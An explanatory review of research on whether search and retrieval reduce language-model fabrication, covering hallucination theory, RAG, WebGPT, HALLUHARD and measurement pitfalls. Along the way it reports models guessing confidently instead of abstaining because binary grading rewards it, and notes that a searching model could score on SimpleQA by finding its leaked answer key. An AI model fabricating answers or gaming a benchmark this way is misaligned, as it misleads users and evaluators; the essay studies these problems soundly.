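# Evidence that tool access and retrieval made AI systems more reliable

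## What tool access, reliability and isolation mean

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. It answers a question by predicting one word after another. Tool access is a model's ability to use something outside itself while answering, such as a search engine, a document store or a code interpreter. Developers add tools partly to let models do more and partly to reduce their mistakes. Experiments can test how well tools reduce mistakes, and the results are relevant to an old claim about AI safety, that a system cut off from the outside world is safe.

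Without tools, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no list of facts for the program to check. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" because that word is by far the most likely continuation. When a user asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist, the model follows the same procedure and can produce a date even if the training text never contained one. That date may be a fabrication, a confident statement that neither the facts nor the model's sources support. Most papers call this hallucination.

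### Why models fabricate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace fabrication to two stages of a model's development. In their opening example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave a different wrong date each time, even though the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew.

The first stage is pretraining, the long initial run of next-word prediction. The paper compares producing a valid answer with a simpler task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can do the simpler task after a fashion: count an answer as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a set threshold. A model that sorts valid answers from errors badly must then also produce errors, and the authors prove a lower limit on how many:

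error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between the probabilities the model assigns and the frequencies in its training text. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The remaining term is the misclassification rate, which is high for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Spelling is different because a model can learn its rules from examples.

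For purely arbitrary facts, the limit is simpler. A pretrained model should fabricate at least about as often as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample missed from the share of items that appear in it only once.

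Fabrication is not inevitable. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never fabricate. Later training could in principle teach a language model to abstain in the same way, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training has not fully done so because of how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

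OpenAI's companion post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds an experiment on the same benchmark. Each model had to answer every question twice and abstain when its answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but the score of right answers minus wrong ones rose from 43 to 52 points per hundred questions. Wrong answers must therefore have dropped from about 28% to about 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy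 would have rejected this improvement. The experiment demonstrates the incentive to guess, but it is harder to say how much of the fabrication in today's models comes from that incentive.

Search directly addresses the first cause, since a fact that appears once or never in the training text may be in a document the model can open. It helps much less with the second because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, binary grading still rewards guessing when a search doesn't produce a confident answer.

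### Three channels

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a program that runs outside the model and that the model uses by generating the call and its inputs. The model writes a short piece of text such as check_weather(). When the call is complete, the model stops writing while a server runs the program and adds the result to the text, and then the model continues from there. The paper sorts tools by function into perception, computation and action. These correspond to three kinds of access, which are receiving information from outside, running computations alongside the model, and taking actions outside it.

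Search uses the incoming channel and is one form of retrieval, which means fetching text from outside the model and adding it to the model's input before it answers. The text may come from a fixed corpus, which is a collection of stored documents that a model can search without an internet connection, or from live web access, which means searching or opening internet pages as they are at that moment. Retrieval makes grounding possible, which means basing an answer on supplied or retrieved text so that the text supports each claim.

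Tool access does not guarantee grounding. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that cites the real SimpleQA paper as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The cited source exists but does not back the claim, so the claim lacks citation support.

A code interpreter uses the computation channel. The model writes a program, the interpreter runs it, and the output goes back to the model. This doesn't require new facts about the world. For example, multiplying two long numbers takes only the numbers and a processor.

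An agent that can post messages or make payments uses the outgoing channel, and either action can be hard to undo. It nearly always uses the incoming channel too, because it has to read a page before it can act on it.

The boundaries are loose, as Wang and colleagues stress. A search engine computes as well as fetches, since it has to rank documents. A single database language can take a square root, read a record or insert a new one. A code interpreter can do the work of all three channels if it has a network connection, but little beyond arithmetic and data processing without one. What a model can reach therefore depends more on a tool's permissions than on the tool's name.

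Isolation, called boxing in older writing, means cutting a model off from outside information, from outside action, or from both. A model can have one kind of access without the other. For example, a model with a fixed corpus and an offline interpreter can look things up and calculate but cannot post or make payments, while a model with a payment tool and no search engine can make payments but cannot look things up.

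### Reliability and safety

The reliability of a system that answers questions has two parts: how often its answers are right, and how often it identifies the ones that are wrong. The second part matters because users can work around a weakness that the system flags. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call it predictability and measure it by comparing a model's stated confidence with its results. A model that reports 80% confidence should succeed about 80% of the time. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a broader engineering definition in its AI risk framework: a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

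Safety is freedom from serious harm. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a constraint and the average severity of the harm when it does. They deliberately leave this score out of their overall reliability figure, because an average would make an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% look fine. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise says that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

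A system can be reliable without being safe. Slides from a USENIX engineering conference describe the lithium battery fires on the Boeing 787, where software shut down various electronics, including ventilation, and left no way to redirect smoke out of the cabin. The software met all of its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. A system can also be unreliable without doing serious harm, as when a chatbot invents a birthday for a pub quiz. An experiment in which search halves the number of wrong answers is therefore direct evidence about reliability, but its implications for safety depend on how much harm the wrong answers would have done and on what else can enter or leave the system through the search connection.

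### How accuracy and fabrication can rise together

When a model can abstain, it may get more answers right without fabricating less. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, first without search and then with it.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 20/50 = 40% |
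| With search | 65 | 30 | 5 | 30% | 30/35 = 86% |

With search, the system answers 25 questions it had previously declined to answer. This raises accuracy by 15 points, but it also adds 10 fabrications.

The measures in the last two columns are both common, and papers often call both "hallucination rate". OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison divides wrong answers by all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions that models take without tools, divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical assistants with memory, uses nearly the same formula. On the invented numbers, the first measure rises by half and the second more than doubles. For the same run with search, one paper could report 30% and another 86%.

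The gap arises because the second measure covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Search reduces these from 50 to 35, and most of the 35 are wrong answers. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose search had produced 85 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 3 abstentions. Wrong answers would fall from 20% to 12% of all questions, but rise from 40% to 80% of the questions not answered correctly. A reader who saw only the second figure would wrongly conclude that search had made the model worse.

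Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate is a share of the 61% of questions it failed to get right, so it hallucinated on about half of all questions. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each got 38.8% right, but Llama fabricated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

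Whether search helped in the invented case depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The model scores 50 − 20*L* without search and 65 − 30*L* with it, and the two scores are equal at *L* = 1.5. At *L* = 1, the model scores 35 with search and 30 without. At *L* = 3, it scores −25 with search and −10 without, so a model that abstained on every question would beat both. Kalai and colleagues would set a penalty of three for a task on which a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. That penalty may suit a question about a drug dose but would be far too strict for a pub quiz.

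### What a paired comparison must hold constant

Researchers measure what a tool contributes with a paired comparison, which tests the same model on the same questions with and without the tool. Using the same questions removes the risk that one set is easier. It also lets researchers see which answers changed, which totals don't show. If the number of right answers rises from 50 to 65, search might have corrected 15 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 35 and made 20 wrong. Search would be much less reliable in the second case, and researchers need a question-by-question record to distinguish the two.

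Pairing also makes the statistical comparison more precise. Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test on 4,326 questions in their 2026 experiment. The test repeatedly swaps the "with" and "without" labels at random within each question and counts how often this produces a difference as large as the observed one.

Everything except the tool should stay the same: the model version, the wording of the questions, the instructions (above all, whether the model may abstain), the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and the grader and its rules. If only the prompt with search says "always give an answer", the experiment also measures the effect of that instruction. When several models are compared, they should all use the same search set-up. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on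 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. By default, every model searched the same August 2025 copy of Wikipedia through the same retrieval program, with at most ten searches per question, and the same judge model graded the answers. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, so the pattern in the invented table is plausible.

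A model that searches also reads and writes more text. In the same study, average token use per correct response doubled from 382 to 765. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Part of a gain could therefore come from the extra computation rather than from the documents. A stricter design would give the model without search the same amount of computation.

Conversations are even harder to pair. Fan and colleagues found that about 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's checkable claims contained fabrications when it had no web search, and about 30% when it did, across 950 conversations. The opening questions were the same in both conditions, but a second model wrote each later question in response to the conversation so far, so the questions differed after the first turn.

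## How retrieval works and how much fabrication it removes

Retrieval adds text to the input from which a language model predicts its next word. Suppose a user asks where an obscure chemist was born. With only the question as input, the model has to produce the town's name from its weights. If the input also includes a biographical paragraph that names the town, the model can copy the name, which is much easier.

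### From question to answer

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues gave the method its usual name, often shortened to RAG, and defined it precisely. Their system combines a retriever, which finds passages, with a generator, a language model that writes the answer.

Preparing the text is a one-time step. The researchers took a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and cut every article into 100-word passages, 21 million in all. A neural network then turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. This network and a matching one for questions had already been trained on quiz questions and search queries to give similar vectors to a question and the passages that answer it.

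When the question about the chemist arrives, the question network turns it into a vector too. To score a passage, the retriever multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. It keeps the passages with the highest scores (50 of them in the main question-answering tests, according to the paper's appendices) and converts the scores into weights. The system then joins each passage to the question separately, and the generator works out how probable an answer is given that passage. The final probability of the answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

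p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage. The second is the generator's probability for the answer, which is the product of each token's probability given the question, the passage and the tokens already written. The result is approximate because the sum leaves out the millions of passages that scored lower.

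In an invented example of this sum, the retriever returns three passages with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two describe the right chemist, who came from Graz, and the third describes a namesake from Linz. The generator gives "Graz" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05 on the three passages, and "Linz" 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Graz then scores 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.59 and Linz scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.26, so the system answers correctly despite the misleading passage. If the retriever had given the namesake's passage a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, Linz would have scored 0.74 and Graz 0.18, and the system would have answered incorrectly. The generator's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the error comes entirely from the retriever's weights.

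Training the combined system adjusted the question network and the generator to raise the summed probability of the correct answer. This indirectly favours useful passages, even though nobody labelled the right passage for each question. The passage vectors stayed fixed, so developers can swap in a newer version of Wikipedia and update what the system can answer without retraining it.

Lewis and colleagues also built a version that redoes the sum at every token, so that different passages can supply different parts of an answer. In one example, the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage had the most influence when the system began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the passages mattered about equally, because the generator could complete the titles from its weights. The researchers checked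 this by giving the start of a title to the same kind of generator without retrieval, and it completed the title.

A system with retrieval still relies partly on knowledge stored in its parameters. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of questions right on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It kept answering in these cases, and about 88% of its answers were wrong by the benchmark's exact-match marking.

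Later systems dropped the explicit sum. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) traces the change to a 2021 design that feeds all the passages to the generator together, so it can combine them as it writes. In today's chatbots, the model usually writes its own search query, reads the results and may then search again. The stages are the same as in the chemist example, and a failure at any of them can spoil the answer. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about a February 2026 test on BBC news questions in six languages, lists these sources of failure: a wrong name in the question, a document without the needed fact, and a document in a language the model reads poorly.

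In 2020, the system answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly, against 34.5% for T5-11B, which answered from memory. T5-11B had 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), while the retrieval system's generator had 400 million. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of retrieval, but Lewis and colleagues also trained their generator, BART, without it. Human raters compared 452 pairs of quiz clues written by the two versions and found the one with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and plain BART more factual in 7.1%. Retrieval also raised accuracy from 64.0% to 72.5% on a task of labelling claims as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia.

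### Why rare facts gain the most

A retriever needs only one document that contains a fact, so retrieval helps most with the rarely mentioned facts that Kalai and colleagues expect models to fabricate. The weights also have limited space for such facts. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of facts a model can recall from its weights is limited by its number of parameters, while the number it can recall through a tool is not. The paper defines a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Kim Perial, birthplace, United Kingdom". A type of model can solve the recall task if, for every possible set of facts, some setting of its weights gives the right value for every name and attribute. In slides with the same title, Odonnat, Houliston and colleagues (2026) state informally that if a model answers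 from its weights alone, its number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. With a suitable lookup tool, a model of fixed size is enough, however many people the database covers.

A counting argument helps explain the ceiling on how many facts a model can store in its weights. Take 1,000 people whose birthdays follow no pattern. There are 365¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of their birthdays, and a design that can learn any of these lists needs at least that many distinguishable settings of its weights. This is about 8.5 bits per person, so ten times as many people require ten times as much storage. A model with a tool copies the name and the attribute into a query, such as "FIND birthplace FOR Kim Perial", and then copies the returned value into its answer. This procedure is the same for every name, so the model doesn't have to store the list.

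The experiments followed the theory closely. The researchers trained small models from scratch on sets of about ten to 100,000 facts and looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them. Without a tool, the required size grew linearly with the number of facts. With a database tool, it stopped growing beyond a certain point. Models trained on only a few facts tended to memorise them even with the tool, and then failed on an unfamiliar database. With more facts, they learned the general rule for writing queries and could use databases they had never seen. Correlated facts needed less storage, which fits Kalai and colleagues' point that facts without a pattern are the hard ones.

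The team also further trained existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising new facts lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Learning to use the tool largely preserved those scores and took far fewer training steps.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a much simpler memory, a single d × d table of weights. It measures the load as p log p / d², where p is the number of stored associations. At a fixed load, p grows slightly more slowly than the number of weights, so here too storing more requires a bigger memory.

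These results concern storage and assume that the tool returns the right value. A web search may return nothing useful, or a page about the namesake from Linz. The proofs therefore show how much a model could recall with ideal retrieval, and only experiments with real search engines can measure how much of that a user gets.

There is some direct evidence that rarity causes models to fabricate. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real items, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist, and some about items that do not exist. Models fabricated more on the obscure real items and abstained more often on the invented ones. The researchers hypothesize that the weights contain no trace of an invented title but just enough of an obscure real one to make a guess worthwhile. Search is well suited to questions about obscure real items because the answers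 exist somewhere outside the model.

If lookup replaces memory, models with very different memories should also score more alike once they can search. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports this pattern for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. Search raised their accuracy by 34.2 to 76.4 points and shrank the gap between the best and the worst from 47.9 points to 5.6. Braintrust sells testing software and designed the comparison to evaluate search products. It introduces the test by noting that models need search for current events, and a model without search is bound to do badly on such questions. Gains of this size may therefore not carry over to other questions.

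### WebGPT, an early model with a browser

Lewis and colleagues' system searched a fixed corpus. The next year, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 live web access through a text-only browser they built, which the model operated by writing commands. It could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, go back, or quote an extract. Before each command, the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and a few other details, and it had no other memory of earlier steps. When it quoted an extract, the program stored the text with the page's title and domain. After browsing ended, the model received the question and the stored quotations and wrote its answer.

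GPT-3 couldn't use the browser at first because it had never seen the commands. The researchers collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the browser and trained the model to imitate them. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a second model to predict those choices. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the second model ranked highest.

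Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. This was better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than humans. The 21-point difference consists of true answers that told the reader little or nothing, as "I have no comment" would. These include the roughly 3% of all answers that were accidentally left blank when the researchers shortened the text.

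These results are weaker evidence about retrieval than they seem. Judges' preferences reflect an answer's coherence and usefulness as well as its accuracy. WebGPT also had training that plain GPT-3 lacked, and its answer was the best of 64 attempts, while GPT-3 had only one. Judges preferred the best-of-64 version 68% of the time over a version that had the same browser but wrote only one answer, so selection alone accounts for a large improvement. On TruthfulQA, humans graded WebGPT's answers, while an automated measure graded GPT-3's.

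The quotations have probably had the most lasting influence of any part of the design. They let the judges check an answer against its stated evidence without researching every question themselves, and later tests of grounding rely on the same idea.

### Detailed answers with sources

HALLUHARD, the February 2026 benchmark by Fan and colleagues, requires a citation for every factual claim and checks whether the source supports it. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Each conversation lasts three turns. To limit costs, the researchers ran only 100 questions in each of the first three fields and all 200 in programming, so each model is scored on 500 conversations. They sampled up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 per field. In programming, where citations are rare, they counted a whole answer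 as a failure if it invented a software package, a function or an installation command.

They tested two models with and without search. The table gives the percentage of claims, or of answers in programming, that failed.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
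| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. Without search, the average was 11 points lower for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for GPT-5 Thinking, and adding search to GPT-5.2 lowered it by another 15.6 points.

The gains are very uneven, with most of them in research and medicine. With search, Opus did slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at law, but neither decline is good evidence of harm. Opus's decline was 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 based on 600 programming answers in each condition. GPT-5.2's was 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. These standard errors understate the uncertainty because they treat the answers as independent, and answers from the same conversation tend to share mistakes. GPT-5.2's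 failure rate at law also changed by more than 2.1 points when the researchers changed only its reasoning effort: it was 28.8% of claims at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Search therefore seems to have given no measurable benefit to Opus at programming or GPT-5.2 at law.

The legal results matter because lawyers already use such systems. Most of the benchmark's legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 assessment of commercial legal research tools, and the rest imitate past Californian bar exams. A citation fails if any detail is wrong, including the year, the court or the page, and a description fails if the source supports only part of it. A third of the claims failed for both models with search. Although the marking is strict, a lawyer who filed such an answer unchecked would take a considerable risk.

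Search also helps much more with one kind of failure than with another. A claim can cite a source that doesn't exist or that has wrong details, or it can cite a real source that doesn't support it. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the reference failed and how often the content failed:

| | Reference failed | Content failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
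| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references for both models. The content column overlaps with the reference column, since a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall failure rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. This share fell from about 45% to 23% for Opus but only from about 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement on research questions therefore came from citing real papers, and its descriptions of those papers were about as unreliable as before.

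Fan and colleagues offer two likely reasons. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have described papers after reading only a title or summary. Opus also cited more encyclopedic pages than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from preferring pages that are easy to read, which helps a general reader more than a researcher who wants the original paper.

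A true statement with the wrong source counts as a failure, so the failure rates don't measure how often the models said something false. The condition without search is especially harsh because the instructions require precise citations, which the model has to recall from its weights. Weights store rare, arbitrary facts badly, including a paper's exact title and year. Part of the measured improvement is therefore in citation, and the experiment can't separate this from any improvement in how often the statements were true.

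The failure rate also rose from turn to turn in every field except programming, where the questions tended to become narrower. Depending on the model, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's earlier answers were part of its input.

### Short questions and everyday conversations

Search does far better when the answer is a single short fact. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 Thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA and that an older model, GPT-4o Search Preview, reaches 90%. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, so 95.1% is close to the highest meaningful score. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 71% without search. Because the models differ, the 24-point gap does not measure the effect of search exactly, but it is too large to be explained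 by GPT-5 Thinking having a better memory.

SimpleQA and HALLUHARD differ in what the model must do after it searches. A SimpleQA question has one answer, often found in a single sentence on a page. HALLUHARD requires many specific statements, each with a source that fully supports it. Search finds the document, and most of the remaining work is reading it carefully.

Ordinary conversations produce much lower error rates than HALLUHARD. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, published with the model in December 2025, reports errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, where another model checked the answers on the web. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), an essay about the release, relays hallucination rates from the news site Mashable of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with a lower rate for GPT-5.2 when browsing was on. Aigazine, an online magazine,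 gives the share of responses with at least one major error as 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% for the same models but doesn't specify whether browsing was on.

Aigazine's figures are probably the ones with browsing on. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it reported 30% fewer responses with errors than for GPT-5.1, in a test that used a search tool. The fall between these two models is 34% in Aigazine's figures and only 14% in Mashable's. If Aigazine's figures are the ones with browsing, it cut the error rate by 57% for GPT-5, 31% for GPT-5.1 and 47% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 would then have been better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it, which would mean that skill at using search does not simply follow from a better memory. The percentages for browsing are tentative because the match between the figures is indirect evidence.

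OpenAI's 2026 system cards are less useful on this point because they compare one model with the next. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses three sets of difficult prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that August's ChatGPT update, repeats the test and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. That fall could come from better memory, better use of search, more abstention or a mixture, and these causes can't be separated by comparing models.

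### What can distort the comparison

The most tempting mistake is to treat two separate tests as a paired comparison. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, present a set of benchmarks from Google that includes one called Parametric, which models take from memory, and one called Search, for which they have a search tool. The percentages of correct answers look like results with and without search:

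| | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* treats the difference between the two benchmarks' scores as the effect of search, and recommends that newsrooms use models with search by default. The recommendation may be sensible, but the scores don't support it, because the two benchmarks use different questions. If the difference did measure the effect of search, search would add less than one point to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and 52 points to GPT-5 mini's.

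The Parametric questions were also chosen to be hard to answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that many users had shown interest in, chose the least common topics among them, and kept only the questions that were difficult for a group of openly available models. All the answers are in Wikipedia, so a model with search might have found many of them easily. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from the tool rather than the choice of questions.

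Scores in the table vary less between models with search, and this pattern partly withstands the objection. Across all 15 models, the Parametric scores span 61 points and the Search scores span 24. The scores of Braintrust's four models also moved closer together with search, and the questions were the same in both conditions. Both results fit the idea that search makes up for differences in memory, though the range can also narrow because a test's questions separate the models less well.

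Graders are another source of error, since most of these experiments use a language model as the judge. Fan and colleagues checked theirs against two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours on just over 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. The agreement is good, but all the claims came from research questions, so the results are weak evidence of how well the judge would do in law or medicine. In Cheng and colleagues' image benchmark, human annotators agreed only 63% of the time when the judge flagged an answer as containing a contradiction.

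Random mistakes by a judge usually make search look less useful than it is. If a judge gets 12% of decisions wrong in both directions, a true fall from 60% to 30% appears as a fall from about 58% to 35%. Mistakes that depend on whether the model used search are more worrying. HALLUHARD, for example, instructs its judge not to count a legal claim as a failure when the judge can't open the source. A model that used search to cite more pages behind paywalls would look more reliable than it was. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned.

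A judge with web access can also share the tested model's errors. If both find the same mistaken page, the judge will mark the mistake as correct. OpenAI acknowledges that the models used to detect errors in its GPT-5.2 test may make errors themselves.

Finally, SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so a model that searches for the exact wording of a question may find a page that reproduces the answer key. It would then score a point without finding independent evidence for the fact. SimpleQA's designers intended it for models without internet access, according to the news site The Decoder, which reported on a study that used the benchmark to test the AI summaries in Google's search results. The study found about nine in ten correct. Google objected that the benchmark contains wrong information and does not resemble what people search for. Neither objection concerns leaked answers,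 which would have made the summaries look better.

Researchers can reduce the problem of leaked answers in several ways. Cheng and colleagues keep half of the Parametric questions private. HALLUHARD asks open-ended questions and checks each claim against its source, so there is no answer key to find. Xie and colleagues' models could search only a stored copy of Wikipedia, and their accuracy on answerable questions still rose. Leaked answers therefore can't explain the whole benefit of search, but they could explain some of the last few points on SimpleQA, where scores are near the ceiling and a model gets the same credit for finding the answer key as for finding the fact.

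## When retrieval makes answers less reliable

In HALLUHARD, search lowered the average failure rate of both models tested with it, but some answers could still have become worse. Retrieval can lead a model to answer a question it should decline, give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right, or repeat false claims from the retrieved text.

### Answering instead of abstaining

Xie and colleagues' January 2026 comparison of nine models is the most direct evidence that search makes models less likely to abstain. Some of its unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or omit essential information, such as a question about the capital of Georgia that doesn't say whether it means the country or the US state. The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar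 length and subject, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.3 points, to 68.8%, and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones by 7.0 points, to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are the same changes as percentages of the starting values.

Whether search pays therefore depends on the mix of questions. Let *f* be the share that are answerable. If a right answer and a correct abstention count equally, search gains 13.3*f* points and loses 7.0(1 − *f*), so it pays when

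*f* > 7.0 / (13.3 + 7.0) ≈ 34%

On the benchmark, where *f* is 50%, search adds about 3 points overall. If a lost abstention counts three times as much as an extra right answer, the threshold rises from 34% to 61%. The share of answerable questions in real use is unknown, because Xie and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from existing benchmarks and not from search logs. Most everyday questions probably have answers, in which case *f* is well above the 34% threshold.

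Much of the loss also comes from one small open model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight models, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while accuracy rose by 12.6 points, which puts their break-even at about 16%. Kimi-K2 abstained correctly slightly more often with search. Search still harmed abstention in most of the models, but by less than the overall average suggests.

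This probably happens because documents record what people know and rarely what they don't. A page about tigers describes their cubs without mentioning that tigers lay no eggs. Xie and colleagues had a judge model sort retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. Six models correctly abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when a search returned only supportive documents, and on 89% to 99% when it returned only discouraging ones. Some of this gap may arise because questions that attract discouraging documents are more obviously unanswerable. But such documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, so models usually read text that makes them more likely to answer.

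More searching made models less likely to abstain when they should. As the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, but its rate of correct abstention kept falling. When six models searched the live web instead of a stored copy of Wikipedia, they gained 0.9 points of accuracy and lost 3.7 points of correct abstention.

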